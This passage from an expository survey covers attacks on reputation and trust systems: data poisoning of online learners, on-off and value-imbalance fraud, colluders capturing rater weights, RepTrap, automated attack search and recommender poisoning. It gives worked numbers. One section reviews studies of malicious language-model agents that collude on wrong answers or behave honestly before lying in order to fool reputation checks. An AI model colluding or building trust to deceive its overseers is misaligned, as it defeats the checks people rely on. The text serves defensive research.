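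They then calculated what share of the traffic an attacker would need if honest requests kept arriving. The malicious requests lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the accepted region, so by the formula the attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic. When they simulated one of the hardest cases, with a calculated share of 15.2 per cent, the attack failed with 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded with 16 per cent.

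Kloft and Laskov argue that the cost of generating fifteen per cent of a busy website's traffic would deter people who attack for profit. Fifteen per cent would also be a large amount of data for a model that learns from a whole marketplace, but a single false report can exceed that share of the data on a seller with few reviews.

### Choosing when to strike

The timing of an attack also matters against a trained model. Wang and Chaudhuri tested this on streams of 400 examples, including images and emails. The attacker could alter up to K examples, and the learner forced every feature into the range from −1 to 1 to rule out extreme values. Wang and Chaudhuri looked for the best alterations by calculating how a small change to each example would affect all the later updates.

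Three attacks were compared, each with a different way of choosing which examples to alter. The Incremental attack repeatedly adjusts whichever example currently has the greatest effect. The Interval attack tries different runs of K consecutive examples and keeps the best run. Teach-and-Reinforce spends part of its budget of alterations on the first examples in the stream and spreads the rest evenly over the remainder. With a budget of 40 and a quarter of it spent at the start, it would alter the first ten examples and then every thirteenth.

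The best time to poison the data depended on the learning rate and on which version of the model mattered to the attacker. When only the final model mattered, the Incremental and Interval attacks poisoned examples near the end of the stream if the learning rate stayed constant or shrank slowly, and at the beginning if it shrank quickly. The late timing matches the seven false reports just before a sale, because a model that keeps learning quickly gives recent data the most influence.

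Teach-and-Reinforce was the most effective attack overall when every version of the model mattered, as it would in a marketplace. The best of the three attacks also did better than simply reversing labels, so an attacker gains from the extra calculation.

Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no version of the model depends heavily on a few examples. One candidate is to predict with the average of the models from the second half of the stream so far. They left this for others to test.

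### Planning without knowing the future

Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker sees the whole stream in advance, which is impossible in a live marketplace. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) asked how much this knowledge helps. Their attacker intercepts each item as it arrives and may alter it before the learner receives it. This attacker knows the learner's current model and the data so far, but not what will come next.

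One approach treats the attack as a control problem, like steering a vehicle through unpredictable wind. Each step adds one penalty for how far the model is from the attacker's target and another for how much the attacker has changed the data item. The attacker tries to keep the total low over time, with later penalties counting slightly less. A large change now may therefore be worthwhile if it avoids many later changes.

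The attacker uses past data to estimate what future data will look like, and simulates a stream from that estimate. The attacker then works out the best series of alterations for the simulated stream, carries out only the first one, and plans again when the next real item arrives. Engineers call this model predictive control. In a second version, which can work without a formula for the learner's update rule, the attacker uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to learn a fixed strategy before the attack begins.

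Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on what the attacker loses by not knowing the true distribution of the data. The extra cost is at most

γCε/(1 − γ)²,

where C is the highest possible cost of one step, γ is the factor that discounts each later step, and ε measures the error in the attacker's estimate of the data. When the data come from a finite set of items, ε shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items the attacker has seen. The guarantee is weak in practice, however. With γ = 0.99, the value in their experiments, the limit is 9,900Cε, while the total cost of any attack is at most 100C. The limit therefore means something only if ε is below about 0.01.

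The experiments are more informative. In a small artificial test, the learner tried to find the centres of two groups of data at −1 and +1, starting from −2 and +2, while the attacker tried to push the two estimates out to −3 and +3. The attacker's total costs over 500 steps were:

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Makes no changes | 3,643 |
| Minimises only the current step's cost | 3,372 |
| Plans 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
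| Uses the strategy learned in advance | 1,267 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

The planner came within one per cent of the attacker who knew the future. It made large changes early, and afterwards needed only small ones to hold the estimates in place. The short-sighted attacker kept making changes that were too small to matter. Zhang and colleagues also ran ten tests on real data sets. The planner did as well as the attacker who knew the future in the seven tests where it could look 80 steps ahead. In the other three it could look only 20 steps ahead, and the strategy learned in advance did better than the planner.

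A greedy attack, which shifts the model as far as possible at each step, was the best strategy against Kloft and Laskov's learner because every point the learner would accept carried the same penalty for the attacker, and each shift added to the last. When larger falsifications carry a larger penalty, the attacker does better by planning ahead. Knowing future data helps the attacker little, at least when the data keep coming from the same distribution, as they did in all these tests.

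An attacker who can alter every incoming item is much stronger than one who can only add reports, and is more like someone who has broken into a data feed than a group of false reviewers. Zhang and colleagues also did not test any filter that might have rejected the large early changes, which are the easiest to notice.

### On-off behaviour

A participant can also manipulate a score by timing its own conduct, even if every report in the system is true. In an on-off attack, the participant alternates between behaving well to build trust and behaving badly to exploit it. According to *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014), the attack works because most trust systems tolerate some failures, such as data damaged by a poor connection.

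Neither a long memory nor a short one solves the problem. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) compares a cumulative average with one that favours recent evidence, in a network of connected devices. The cumulative average was slow to react when the attacks began. The average that favoured recent evidence reacted quickly, but the attacker's score also recovered quickly during the next period of good behaviour. Under both methods, an operator checking the scores every 50 time steps would repeatedly have judged the attacker's data usable.

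The beta score has the same weakness. Suppose a seller repeatedly makes seven honest sales and then commits three frauds. Without forgetting, the seller's score approaches 0.70 and stays there. With λ = 0.9, it settles into a cycle between 0.57 and 0.75 and peaks just before each round of fraud, so a buyer who requires at least 0.70 would still trust the seller at that point.

The usual remedy is to make trust fall faster than it rises. In the 2014 streaming paper, a score counts as resistant to on-off attacks if a run of bad acts lowers it by more than an equal run of good acts would raise it. This test is too easy to pass. The beta score with λ = 0.9 passes it, even though the seller in the example can repeat the cycle forever. From 0.75, three bad reports lower that score by 0.18, while three good ones raise it by only 0.05.

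Stronger remedies slow the recovery of trust. In *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019), a computer behaved well for five tasks, reached a trust value of 0.8165 and then began giving false feedback. Its trust fell quickly but was back at 0.8045 after only four more tasks. When the designers added a forgetting factor and a "circuit breaker", the breaker tripped at the sixth task and trust then rose slowly. The breaker probably caused most of the improvement, because forgetting alone tends to speed up recovery.

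*An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) uses a penalty that grows with the number of bad transactions. It reports that the trust score stayed consistent when a service provider behaved well for 70 seconds and then badly for 30, and also when the order was reversed. *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026), which deals with servers that store data close to mobile users, adds a correction that keeps a server from gaining high trust after only a few good interactions.

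Growing penalties can badly hurt honest participants, though. Suppose the first bad report adds 1 to a seller's count of bad reports, the second adds 2, the third adds 3, and so on, with no forgetting. An honest seller who loses 2 per cent of parcels in the post would score 0.82 after 1,000 sales and 0.33 after 10,000, compared with 0.98 under the ordinary rule. The penalty also helps slanderers. It would take only 45 false bad reports to push the seller with 1,000 good reports below 0.5, whereas under the ordinary rule that seller could withstand 1,000.

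A fairer system would have to distinguish accidents from strategy. In *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015) describe weaknesses in existing schemes for letting participants win back trust, and propose one meant to separate temporary errors from disguised misbehaviour. They support it with analysis and simulations of a wireless sensor network. Salehi-Abari and White, in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, criticise models that handle good and bad feedback separately. A model that combined the two could detect that a seller always commits three frauds after seven good sales, although a seller who knew about the check could vary the pattern.

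### Small honest sales, then a large fraud

Many reputation models count each transaction equally, whatever its value. A seller can therefore build a record on cheap goods and then cheat on something expensive. Researchers call this the value-imbalance attack. After 50 honest sales at $10 each, worth $500 in total, a seller's beta score is 0.98. If the seller then takes $2,000 for an item and never sends it, the score drops only to 0.96.

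*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested this and related attacks in a simulated marketplace with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a cheating strategy. Every buyer reported honestly and could see all the others' reports, to give the reputation systems the best possible chance. Strategic sellers could still cheat successfully under a number of published systems, even without knowing which system the market used. Kerr and Cohen accept that critics may think two thirds is too high a share of cheats, but reply that a protection against cheating should not fail when there is a lot of it.

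One correction is to weight each report by the value of the sale, which would lower the seller's score in the example above to about 0.20. Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2013), in *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce*, propose a gentler version in which the change in reputation grows with the value of the transaction. They illustrate it with a seller who completes five honest sales worth 700 each and then cheats on one worth 2,000. The fraud lowers the seller's reputation by more than any one of the honest sales raised it. But their formula multiplies the change by a factor between 0.5 and 1. From the same starting point, the largest fraud can therefore lower reputation by at most twice as much as the smallest honest sale raises it.

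Weighting by value also makes large fake sales more useful to attackers. Two accomplices could report a $2,000 sale between them without exchanging any goods, and might pay only the platform's commission.

Basic Trunits, a system Kerr and Cohen also examined, limits what a seller can do with a good record. For each sale, the seller must put up a number of trust units that depends on the sale's value, and the system holds them until the buyer reports. The seller gets the units back with some extra if it was honest and loses them if it cheated. So a seller with a record of $10 sales cannot suddenly offer a $2,000 item. But a seller whose business stays the same size gradually collects more units than it needs, and can cheat with the surplus without harming its business.

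Holding the units until the buyer reports back also helps against reputation lag, the delay between a fraud and the first complaint. In Kerr and Cohen's simulation, buyers found out after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them, so a seller taking 20 orders a day could collect 280 payments while keeping a perfect score. Shortening the model's memory would not help, because it has no bad reports to learn from yet.

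The hardest case is a seller who plans to leave. Kerr and Cohen call this the exit problem and say it affects most systems, including Basic Trunits. In their simulated market, a quarter of the price of an honest sale is profit, so a $2,000 sale earns an honest seller $500 and a cheating seller the full $2,000. Earning the extra $1,500 honestly would take another $6,000 of sales. A seller who expects to sell less than that before leaving earns more by cheating, even if the score falls to zero the next day.

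## Attacks on the weights given to raters

Learned rater weights are supposed to limit the harm a dishonest rater can do. They also give attackers a new target, because a false rating does more damage when its source has a high weight.

Since a model rarely knows the true answer, it often judges raters by how close their ratings are to the consensus. De Kerchove and Van Dooren's iterative filtering, the loop described earlier, gives each rater a weight of c − d, where d is the rater's average squared distance from the consensus. They also studied a harsher version that uses 1/d.

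### How three colluders capture the loop

Suppose ten sources report a temperature that is really 20 degrees, and the model uses the harsher weights. Seven honest sources report 20, and three colluders report 60. The plain average is 32. Each honest source is 12 degrees from that average and gets a weight of 1/144, while each colluder is 28 degrees away and gets 1/784. The weighted average is 22.9. It drops to 20.1 in the next round and then to 20, and by then the colluders have almost no influence.

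Now suppose two colluders report 60 and their accomplice reports 28.9. The other nine reports add up to 260, and 260/9 is 28.9, so the accomplice's report matches the average of all ten. The first round produces these weights:

| Report | Number of sources | Distance from the average | Weight of each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 8.89 | 0.013 |
| 60 | 2 | 31.11 | 0.001 |
| 28.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

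The accomplice has more than 99.99 per cent of the weight, so the next consensus is 28.9. This makes the accomplice look even more accurate, and the loop settles at that value. The two reports of 60 now have almost no weight, but they have already shifted the first average. If they had been 600, the accomplice could have reported 148.9 and the loop would have settled on that.

Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues (2013) described this attack in *Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks* and tried it on temperature readings from ten sensors. When two sensors falsely reported about 13 degrees, the loop gave them very little weight and settled at 19.4, within the range of the honest readings. When a third dishonest sensor also reported the average of all ten readings, 18.45, the loop settled on that figure, a degree below the lowest honest reading. The attack needs at least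 two dishonest sources, one to distort the average and one to match it. The attacker must also know roughly what the others have reported, which is easy where reports are public.

The harsher weights are vulnerable because 1/d has no upper limit. Even without an attack, the loop can end up copying a single source. In another example from Rezvani and colleagues, with eight sensors and no attacker, it settled after six rounds on exactly the readings of one sensor, which does little harm if that sensor is honest.

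The weight c − d is harder to exploit because it can't exceed c. If the model sets c so that the farthest source gets no weight, the loop in the worked example ends at 21.1 instead of 28.9. In simulations by Rezvani and colleagues, c − d also withstood collusion better than 1/d, though it was much less accurate than without an attack. Against crude outliers, 1/d did well and c − d was badly skewed. So punishing outliers harshly protects the model from crude false ratings but gives more power to an attacker who can match the average.

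### Starting from a better estimate

Rezvani and colleagues attribute the weakness to how the loop starts. If every source begins with the same weight, the first consensus is the plain average, which an attacker can easily shift. They replace that average with an estimate based on how the sensors differ from one another.

If two sensors measure the same temperature, subtracting one reading from the other cancels the temperature and leaves the difference between their errors. Over many readings, the average difference shows how much higher one sensor tends to read than the other, and the variation in the difference shows their combined noise. By comparing all the pairs, the method estimates each sensor's bias and noise. It then computes a weighted average that favours the less noisy sensors and uses it as the starting point for the loop.

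The last step looks for colluders. The errors of an honest sensor should roughly follow a bell curve, because they have many small causes. The errors of a colluding sensor that keeps matching a distorted average should follow a different pattern. The method removes sensors whose errors fail a statistical test for a bell curve and recalculates the estimate from the rest, without running the loop again.

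In simulations with 20 sensors and 400 readings from each, the original 1/d loop settled on the accomplice's readings after about five rounds. With the new starting point, it took about 29 rounds to settle and was nearly as accurate as with no attack. But Rezvani and colleagues say attackers could still shift the results considerably when the new starting point was the only defence. With eight colluders and the gentler weights, removing suspected colluders greatly improved accuracy.

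One weak point is the assumption that the sensors' biases cancel out. If the sources in the worked example kept the same offsets over many readings, it would make the honest ones look 8.9 degrees too low and the accomplice look unbiased. The method would then depend on the test for a bell curve, and an accomplice who knew about the test could add bell-shaped noise to each report.

The repair is also hard to apply in a marketplace. Neighbouring sensors can measure the same quantity hundreds of times, but most customers rate only a few sellers, and star ratings rarely follow a bell curve. A platform may do better to base its initial weights on tasks whose answers it has verified.

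### Camouflage

A lone attacker can earn weight by rating honestly for a while and then start lying, which researchers call camouflage. This resembles the on-off attack, except that the attacker builds a reputation as a rater rather than as a seller.

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and an honest rater is typically 0.1 away from the consensus, because opinions differ. The rater's average squared distance is 0.01. An attacker whose only rating is a lie, 0.6 away from the consensus, has an average of 0.36, so the 1/d rule gives the attacker 1/36 of an honest rater's weight. If the attacker first rates 35 other items at their published scores, the average drops to 0.01 and the lie counts as much as an honest rating. With 99 copied ratings, the lie counts 2.8 times as much as an honest rating.

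When raters gain weight by agreeing with the consensus, an attacker can gain more by copying existing ratings than by rating honestly, because honest raters sometimes disagree with the consensus. The copied ratings do no damage themselves, so a filter that looks for harmful ratings can't detect the attack until the attacker submits a false one. Some designs avoid rewarding copies, such as the influence limiter, which gives raters credit only for improving on the existing score.

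### Judging crowd workers without an answer key

Companies that pay crowds of people to label images or documents face a similar problem. They usually give each task to several workers and have no answer key for most tasks. Statistical methods that build on Dawid and Skene's 1979 model estimate the answers and the workers' error rates together. They use the estimated answers to judge how accurate each worker is, then use those judgements to improve the estimated answers.

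For a yes-or-no question, if workers make mistakes independently, the best weight for a worker who is right with probability p is

ln(p / (1 − p)).

A worker who is right 80 per cent of the time has a weight of 1.39. At 99 per cent the weight is 4.60, more than three 80 per cent workers combined. An attacker who matches the consensus on 99 of 100 tasks can therefore outvote three honest 80 per cent workers on the remaining one. If the model used p itself as the weight, the attacker would lose, with 0.99 against their combined 2.40. The logarithmic formula makes the best use of honest workers, but it also gives an attacker much more weight for building a good record.

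Several fake workers can build that record without doing the tasks well. If they all give the same answers, the model treats their agreement as independent evidence that they are right. If they also outnumber the honest workers on most tasks, the model may estimate an honest worker's accuracy at only 20 per cent. The formula then gives that worker a weight of −1.39, so each of their votes counts as evidence against the answer it supports. Setting a minimum of 50 per cent for p would prevent negative weights, but honest workers would still lose their influence.

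### RepTrap

An attacker can also lower the weight of honest raters by making them appear wrong. *RepTrap* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that does this using items with few ratings. The attackers outvote the honest raters on such an item, the system accepts the false verdict, and the honest raters lose reputation for disagreeing with it. The attackers also gain reputation, which makes it easier to outvote honest raters on the next item.

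Suppose a site labels each product good or bad by weighted vote. Each rater's weight is a beta score based on how often the rater has agreed with the site's verdicts, and every rater starts with a weight of 1/2. Five honest customers have called a popular product good, and three attackers want the site to call it bad. If the attackers vote straight away, they lose 2.5 to 1.5.

Instead, the attackers look for two obscure products that have one vote each, from two different customers among the five. They vote against both products and win easily. The system now counts one wrong verdict for each of those two customers, giving them a weight of 1/3, and two right verdicts for each attacker, giving them a weight of 3/4. When the attackers then vote against the popular product, they win by 2.25 to 2.17. The whole attack takes nine false votes and no extra accounts. The five honest customers then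 lose more weight because they were outvoted, and the attackers' weight rises to 4/5.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack using real data and models of user behaviour. They found that it took less effort than other known attacks with similar goals and damaged the reputations of both users and items. Limiting the number of accounts an attacker can open doesn't prevent it, because the attacker takes the extra influence from honest raters.

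In *Voting systems with trust mechanisms in cyberspace*, a later paper on the same attack, Feng, Sun and colleagues proposed two defences. One hides which users have rated which items, making useful traps harder for attackers to find. The other includes a measure of how robust the evidence is in the trust calculation. In the example above, a rule that ignored verdicts based on fewer than five votes would have made both traps worthless. Feng and colleagues report that the defences reduced the attack's success rate and greatly increased the resources it needed.

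A public ledger such as the ERC-8004 registry of AI agents cannot hide who rated what. Most agents there have few ratings, so if a service weighted reviewers by their agreement with one another, attackers would find many agents on which they could outvote honest reviewers and so reduce those reviewers' weight.

### Searching for attacks automatically

Designers usually test a trust system against attacks that experts already know about, such as ballot stuffing. Güneş, Tran-Thanh and Norman instead used a computer search to find attacks without any knowledge of the system's weaknesses (*Identifying Vulnerabilities in Trust and Reputation Systems*, 2019). The search tries different sets of false reports, checks how far each one moves the attacker up the rankings, and keeps the best.

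The simulated market had 20 service providers and 20 witnesses. The attacker was one of the providers and controlled two witnesses. It could add a limited number of false reports (between 4 and 20 in one set of tests) and choose how to divide them between the two witnesses. Each witness could send false reports about only one provider, but these could be good or bad. The search tried just 1 per cent of the possible combinations. Güneş and colleagues ran 3,000 simulated markets for each setting and tested five ways of calculating trust:

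- a plain average;
- the beta score, with a filter that discards reports far from the majority;
- TRAVOS, which reduces the influence of witnesses it considers unreliable;
- HABIT, a statistical model that learns how each witness tends to report;
- EigenTrust, which gives more influence to participants whom other trusted participants trust.

The attacker gained at least two places on average against every system. EigenTrust and TRAVOS were the most vulnerable, and many systems did worse than the plain average. Güneş and colleagues didn't isolate the reason, but a system that adjusts its trust in witnesses gives an attacker more to manipulate than an average does.

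The most effective attacks on all five systems combined false reports about the attacker with false reports about a competitor. Pure self-promotion was the second most common result of the search, but it moved the attacker up fewer places. A smaller example shows why the combination works. A provider ranks third of five with a trust score of 0.62, behind competitors with 0.63 and 0.72. The search uses one false report to praise the provider and four to criticise the two competitors. Their scores fall to 0.59 and 0.62, while the provider's rises to 0.63, which puts it first. A monitor checking for sudden jumps in the provider's own score would measure a rise of only 0.01.

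Güneş and colleagues did not run expert-designed attacks alongside their search, so the study doesn't measure how much an attacker gains from automation. Their attacker also saw all the evidence, knew which system was in use and paid no more to recruit a trusted witness than any other. But a longer search might have found stronger attacks.

A simple random search for attacks did at least as well as a more elaborate method that assumes similar attacks have similar effects. This is a problem for defenders because anyone with a copy of the system can run a random search.

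### Language models that rank one another

Groups of language models now use similar weights to decide which answer to trust. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe a company's network in which independently run models answer a question and then compare one another's answers in pairs. Each model has a reputation R, which the network updates by

R ← αR + (1 − α) · accuracy.

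The number α works like a forgetting factor. The network also takes a model's agreement with the consensus into account, so colluding models that controlled the consensus could gain influence. The network requires newcomers to pass tests that take computing power, which makes fake identities harder to create.

The company reports 85.9 per cent accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 68.7 per cent for a majority vote of the same models. It also reports that misleading or irrelevant text in the questions reduced accuracy by only 0.12 per cent. That test covers bad input from users, not models that collude in the ranking.

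### MiniRep

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied colluding models directly in *MiniRep*. Their system handles the last stage of a multi-agent debate, where a rule combines several AI agents' answers to the same question. MiniRep, rather than the other agents, scores each answer. Three quarters of the score normally comes from a small language model trained to recognise correct answers, and the rest comes mainly from agreement among the agents.

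After each task, MiniRep updates a long-term record of every agent's quality:

q̄ ← ((12 + n)q̄ + q) / (13 + n).

Here q is the quality of the latest answer, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of earlier valid answers. The record starts at 0.30, as if the agent had already given twelve answers of that quality. A second record follows recent quality, moving 30 per cent of the way towards an answer worse than the record but only 8 per cent of the way towards a better one.

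Suppose an agent gives thirty answers of quality 0.9 and then one of quality 0. Its long-term record falls only from 0.73 to 0.71, but its recent record falls from 0.85 to 0.60. The agent needs another 22 good answers to restore the recent record. MiniRep calculates the agent's historical weight from these records, similar ones based on the small model's judgements, and any past suspicious behaviour.

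It then adjusts that weight before the vote:

weight = historical weight × exp(3(q − median q) − 8r) × m.

The risk score r rises if the current answer or the agent's past behaviour looks suspicious, and m is a further penalty. If MiniRep blocks an answer, r is at least 0.9 and m is at most 0.01. Together they cut the weight by a factor of more than 100,000, so even an agent with an excellent record can lose almost all its weight on the current question.

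MiniRep also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. Three equally weighted copies together get at most 1.11 times the weight of one, so an attacker gains little by adding copies. The limit works only if the system correctly identifies which model each agent uses.

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious. In three of the seven attacks, the malicious agents coordinated on a wrong answer that was chosen at random, chosen for maximum damage, or supported with varied arguments. Two attacks used camouflage, with 30 honest tasks before the first lie, and in one of these only some of the malicious agents lied at a time. The other two made a small change to an honest answer, such as a different arithmetic operation. With four mixes of strong and weak models and four ways of choosing the malicious agents, this made 112 attack conditions for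 each set of 100 tasks. The table gives average scores in per cent:

| Task | Condition | Equal votes | Beta score | EigenTrust | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | No attack | 59.3 | 55.3 | 56.0 | 66.8 |
| Mathematics | Attack | 43.8 | 54.4 | 42.0 | 62.0 |
| Programming | No attack | 79.5 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 77.8 |
| Programming | Attack | 51.8 | 73.9 | 77.9 | 78.2 |
| Emotion labels, exact match | No attack | 18.5 | 21.5 | 17.8 | 21.8 |
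| Emotion labels, exact match | Attack | 10.7 | 19.6 | 12.4 | 21.2 |

In mathematics, MiniRep beat all seven alternatives in 84 of the 112 attack conditions. But the attacks lowered its accuracy by 4.8 points on average, compared with 0.9 for the beta score. MiniRep's lead under attack comes mostly from its higher accuracy when there is no attack. On programming tasks, its advantage over EigenTrust was only 0.2 points, and on a more lenient measure of the emotion labels, the beta score did better than MiniRep under attack (34.9 compared with 33.9).

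The comparison also favours MiniRep because only MiniRep could use the small model's judgements before the vote. The other methods that keep a reputation had the same judgements but used them afterwards, to update their weights. Some of MiniRep's advantage may therefore come from checking the current answer rather than from a better way of learning reputations. Zhang and colleagues did not run a version without the small model, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

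In the camouflage tests on programming, with seven agents on strong models and three on weak ones, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight conditions and tied in two. When all the malicious agents lied on every task after the first 30, the score for equal voting fell from 83 per cent to between 45 and 48, while MiniRep scored 81 or 82. The best alternative in each condition scored between 78 and 81, so ordinary reputation weights already prevented most of the damage.

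MiniRep's detector for malicious answers caught only about 35 per cent of them in mathematics and 10 per cent in programming. The small model gave a low score to about 98 per cent of the false mathematical answers, but also to about 45 per cent of the other answers, some of which were wrong too.

The tests had no rounds of debate, so the malicious agents could not try to persuade the others. Zhang and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knows the small model and designs wrong answers that it will accept. Such an answer would get a high weight in the current vote and improve the attacker's record for the next one.

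## Crafted interactions against trained models

The attacks described so far mostly follow fixed patterns, such as praising a friend, slandering a rival, or copying the consensus and then lying. When a trained model produces the scores, an attacker who knows enough about it can calculate which false records will change it most. A fake account's rating of one film can raise another film's score, because the model learns from both together, so the false records need not look like praise or slander.

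### The two-level problem

Let H be the honest records, F the fake ones and θ the model's coefficients. The platform trains its model by finding

θ*(F) = the θ that minimises L(θ; H) + L(θ; F),

where L is the total error of the model's predictions on a set of records. The attacker then looks for

the allowed F that maximises G(θ*(F)),

where G measures how well the retrained model serves the attacker. G might be the average rating that the model predicts for the attacker's product. "Allowed" covers the attacker's limits, such as the number of accounts, the number of ratings per account and the range of the scale. Researchers call this a bi-level problem because one optimisation sits inside another.

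Attackers cannot practically test every combination of fake ratings. A single fake account can rate 20 products from one to five stars in 5²⁰ ways, about 95 trillion, and testing each one would mean retraining the model. Attackers therefore calculate a gradient, which measures how much G would change, after retraining, if one fake rating rose slightly.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, derived this gradient for matrix factorisation, a common type of recommender. The model describes each user's tastes with a short list of numbers u and each item with a list v, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists and adding up. In the simplest case each list has one number. After training, an item's number is

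v = (sum of u × rating over its raters) / (λ + sum of u² over its raters),

where λ here is a small constant that keeps the numbers from growing too large. If a fake user with taste u_f raises its rating of the item by one, v changes by

u_f / (λ + sum of u²).

Suppose λ = 1 and the item has nine honest raters, each with u = 1. A fake user with u_f = 1 moves v by 1/11, or about 0.09, for each extra star. A fake user with u_f = 2 moves it by 2/14, or about 0.14. The value of u_f depends on the fake user's other ratings, so the attacker can choose those ratings to make the account more influential. The formula is approximate because it holds all the other values fixed, while retraining would change them too.

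Li and colleagues start with random fake ratings and train the model on the real and fake data together. They then calculate the gradient and move every fake rating a small step in the direction that helps the attacker, resetting any that leave the scale to the nearest limit. They repeat the training and adjustment until the fake ratings settle.

### Working from a substitute

The loop needs the honest data, the training method and its settings. Li and colleagues give the attacker all of these to study the worst case. An outsider usually has less, and builds a substitute model instead. The outsider calculates fake records that work on the substitute, then submits them to the real platform, hoping they work there too.

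*Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) uses a matrix factorisation model as a substitute for a recommender that the attacker cannot inspect. In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026), the attacker sends the real recommender a limited number of queries, trains a substitute to return the same ranked lists, and uses the substitute's gradients to choose which interactions to inject.

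*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) notes that attacks computed on one fixed substitute model work well against that substitute, but that their effect on other models is uncertain and largely outside the attacker's control. It proposes a third level of optimisation, in which the attacker searches all models within a small distance of the trained substitute for the one on which the fake data work worst, then improves the data against that model. Fake data that succeed against this model should depend less on the substitute's peculiarities.

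### Recommenders

Attackers used rules of thumb to build fake profiles before anyone calculated them. To promote an item, each fake account gives it the top rating, and the rules differ in how the account rates other items. A random attack gives random ratings to a selection of other items. An average attack gives each selected item its mean rating, so that the account resembles a typical user. A bandwagon attack adds top ratings for very popular items, which many real users also like.

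Fake profiles' resemblance to real users matters because many recommenders predict a person's rating from people with similar tastes. Suppose a site averages the ratings of a user's ten nearest neighbours, who on average give a film three stars. If three fake accounts replace three of these neighbours and each gives five stars, the prediction rises to 3.6. A bandwagon attack requires knowing only which items are popular, while an average attack requires the items' mean ratings, which most shops display. In studies of these attacks, fake profiles typically make up 1 to 5 per cent of users.

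Attacks based on rules of thumb ignore the algorithm they target, and Li and colleagues argued that testing only against such attacks could make a recommender look safer than it is. Their optimised attacker can pursue different goals by changing its objective, G. One version makes the predictions as wrong as possible, and another raises or lowers the predictions for chosen items. A third promotes an item but subtracts a penalty for every other prediction that changes, so that the attack leaves few traces. They also described how to generate fake users whose ratings resemble those of normal users. They tested their methods on recorded ratings, not on a live site.

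Later work refined how attackers choose target users and disguise fake ones. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) studied recommenders that show each person a short list, and estimated each user's influence on the result to decide which users to concentrate on. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) combined success on other models and resemblance to real users in the attacker's goal, with an adjustable weight between them.

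*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Vo and Nguyen, 2026) describes a system that needs no tuning for each target. A coordinator program directs a group of AI agents, which switch roles during the campaign and adapt to different kinds of recommender. Vo and Nguyen report that, with the same number of fake profiles and ratings, their system promoted the target item more than strong earlier attacks did, disturbed other recommendations less and ran more efficiently. They also report that it weakened several standard detectors. They conclude that defences may have to deal with whole campaigns that adapt, as well as isolated fake profiles.

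### Networks that predict trust between users

Some reputation models treat users as a network, in which each rating is a link from one user to another. A graph neural network learns a list of numbers for each user by repeatedly combining the user's numbers with their neighbours', then uses these lists to predict whether one user will trust another. A false link therefore affects the target's numbers, then those of the target's neighbours, and so on.

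Usman and Lee (2025), in *DGTEN*, built such a model and tested it on ratings from two Bitcoin trading sites. Bitcoin-OTC has 5,881 users and 35,592 ratings, about 90 per cent of them positive. Bitcoin-Alpha has 3,775 users and 24,186 ratings, about 94 per cent positive. DGTEN divides the history into successive periods, learns from the earlier ones and predicts the ratings in the next. Usman and Lee added false ratings to the recorded data in four ways:

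| Attack | Targets | False ratings |
|---|---|---|
| False praise | A random 10% of users with more distrust than trust | One trust rating for each link the target already has |
| Bad-mouthing | A random 10% of users with more trust than distrust | One distrust rating for each link the target already has |
| On-off | As for bad-mouthing | As for bad-mouthing in one period, none in the next |
| Slow poisoning | A share of distrusted users that grows to as much as 15% | As for false praise |

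These attacks add many false ratings about each target. A user who has received six ratings and given four has ten links and receives one false rating for each, so ten of the sixteen ratings about that user are false. The share is smaller across the whole network. Each rating counts as a link for two users, so a tenth of the users have about a fifth as many links as there are ratings. Bad-mouthing them therefore adds about one false rating for every five honest ones. False praise adds far fewer, because few users on these sites are widely distrusted.

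A model that always predicted "trust" would be right about nine times in ten, so plain accuracy is a poor measure here. Usman and Lee mainly use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. Without an attack, DGTEN scored 0.437 on Bitcoin-OTC and 0.405 on Bitcoin-Alpha when it predicted one period ahead. It was still often wrong about who would distrust whom, but it did better than TrustGuard, an earlier model that also tracks trust over time, which scored 0.389 and 0.362.

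On Bitcoin-OTC, DGTEN kept 94 to 98 per cent of its clean performance against false praise and slow poisoning when it predicted one period ahead, and 99 per cent against false praise over several periods. The on-off attack did more damage, but the defended model still reached about 94 per cent. In the comparisons Usman and Lee highlight for this network, DGTEN did roughly 8 to 11 per cent better than TrustGuard. On Bitcoin-Alpha, DGTEN did 2 to 3 per cent better with false praise in the data than without it. Usman and Lee attribute this to the sparser network, which they think makes suspicious links easier to isolate, though a simpler explanation is that the attack was weak there.

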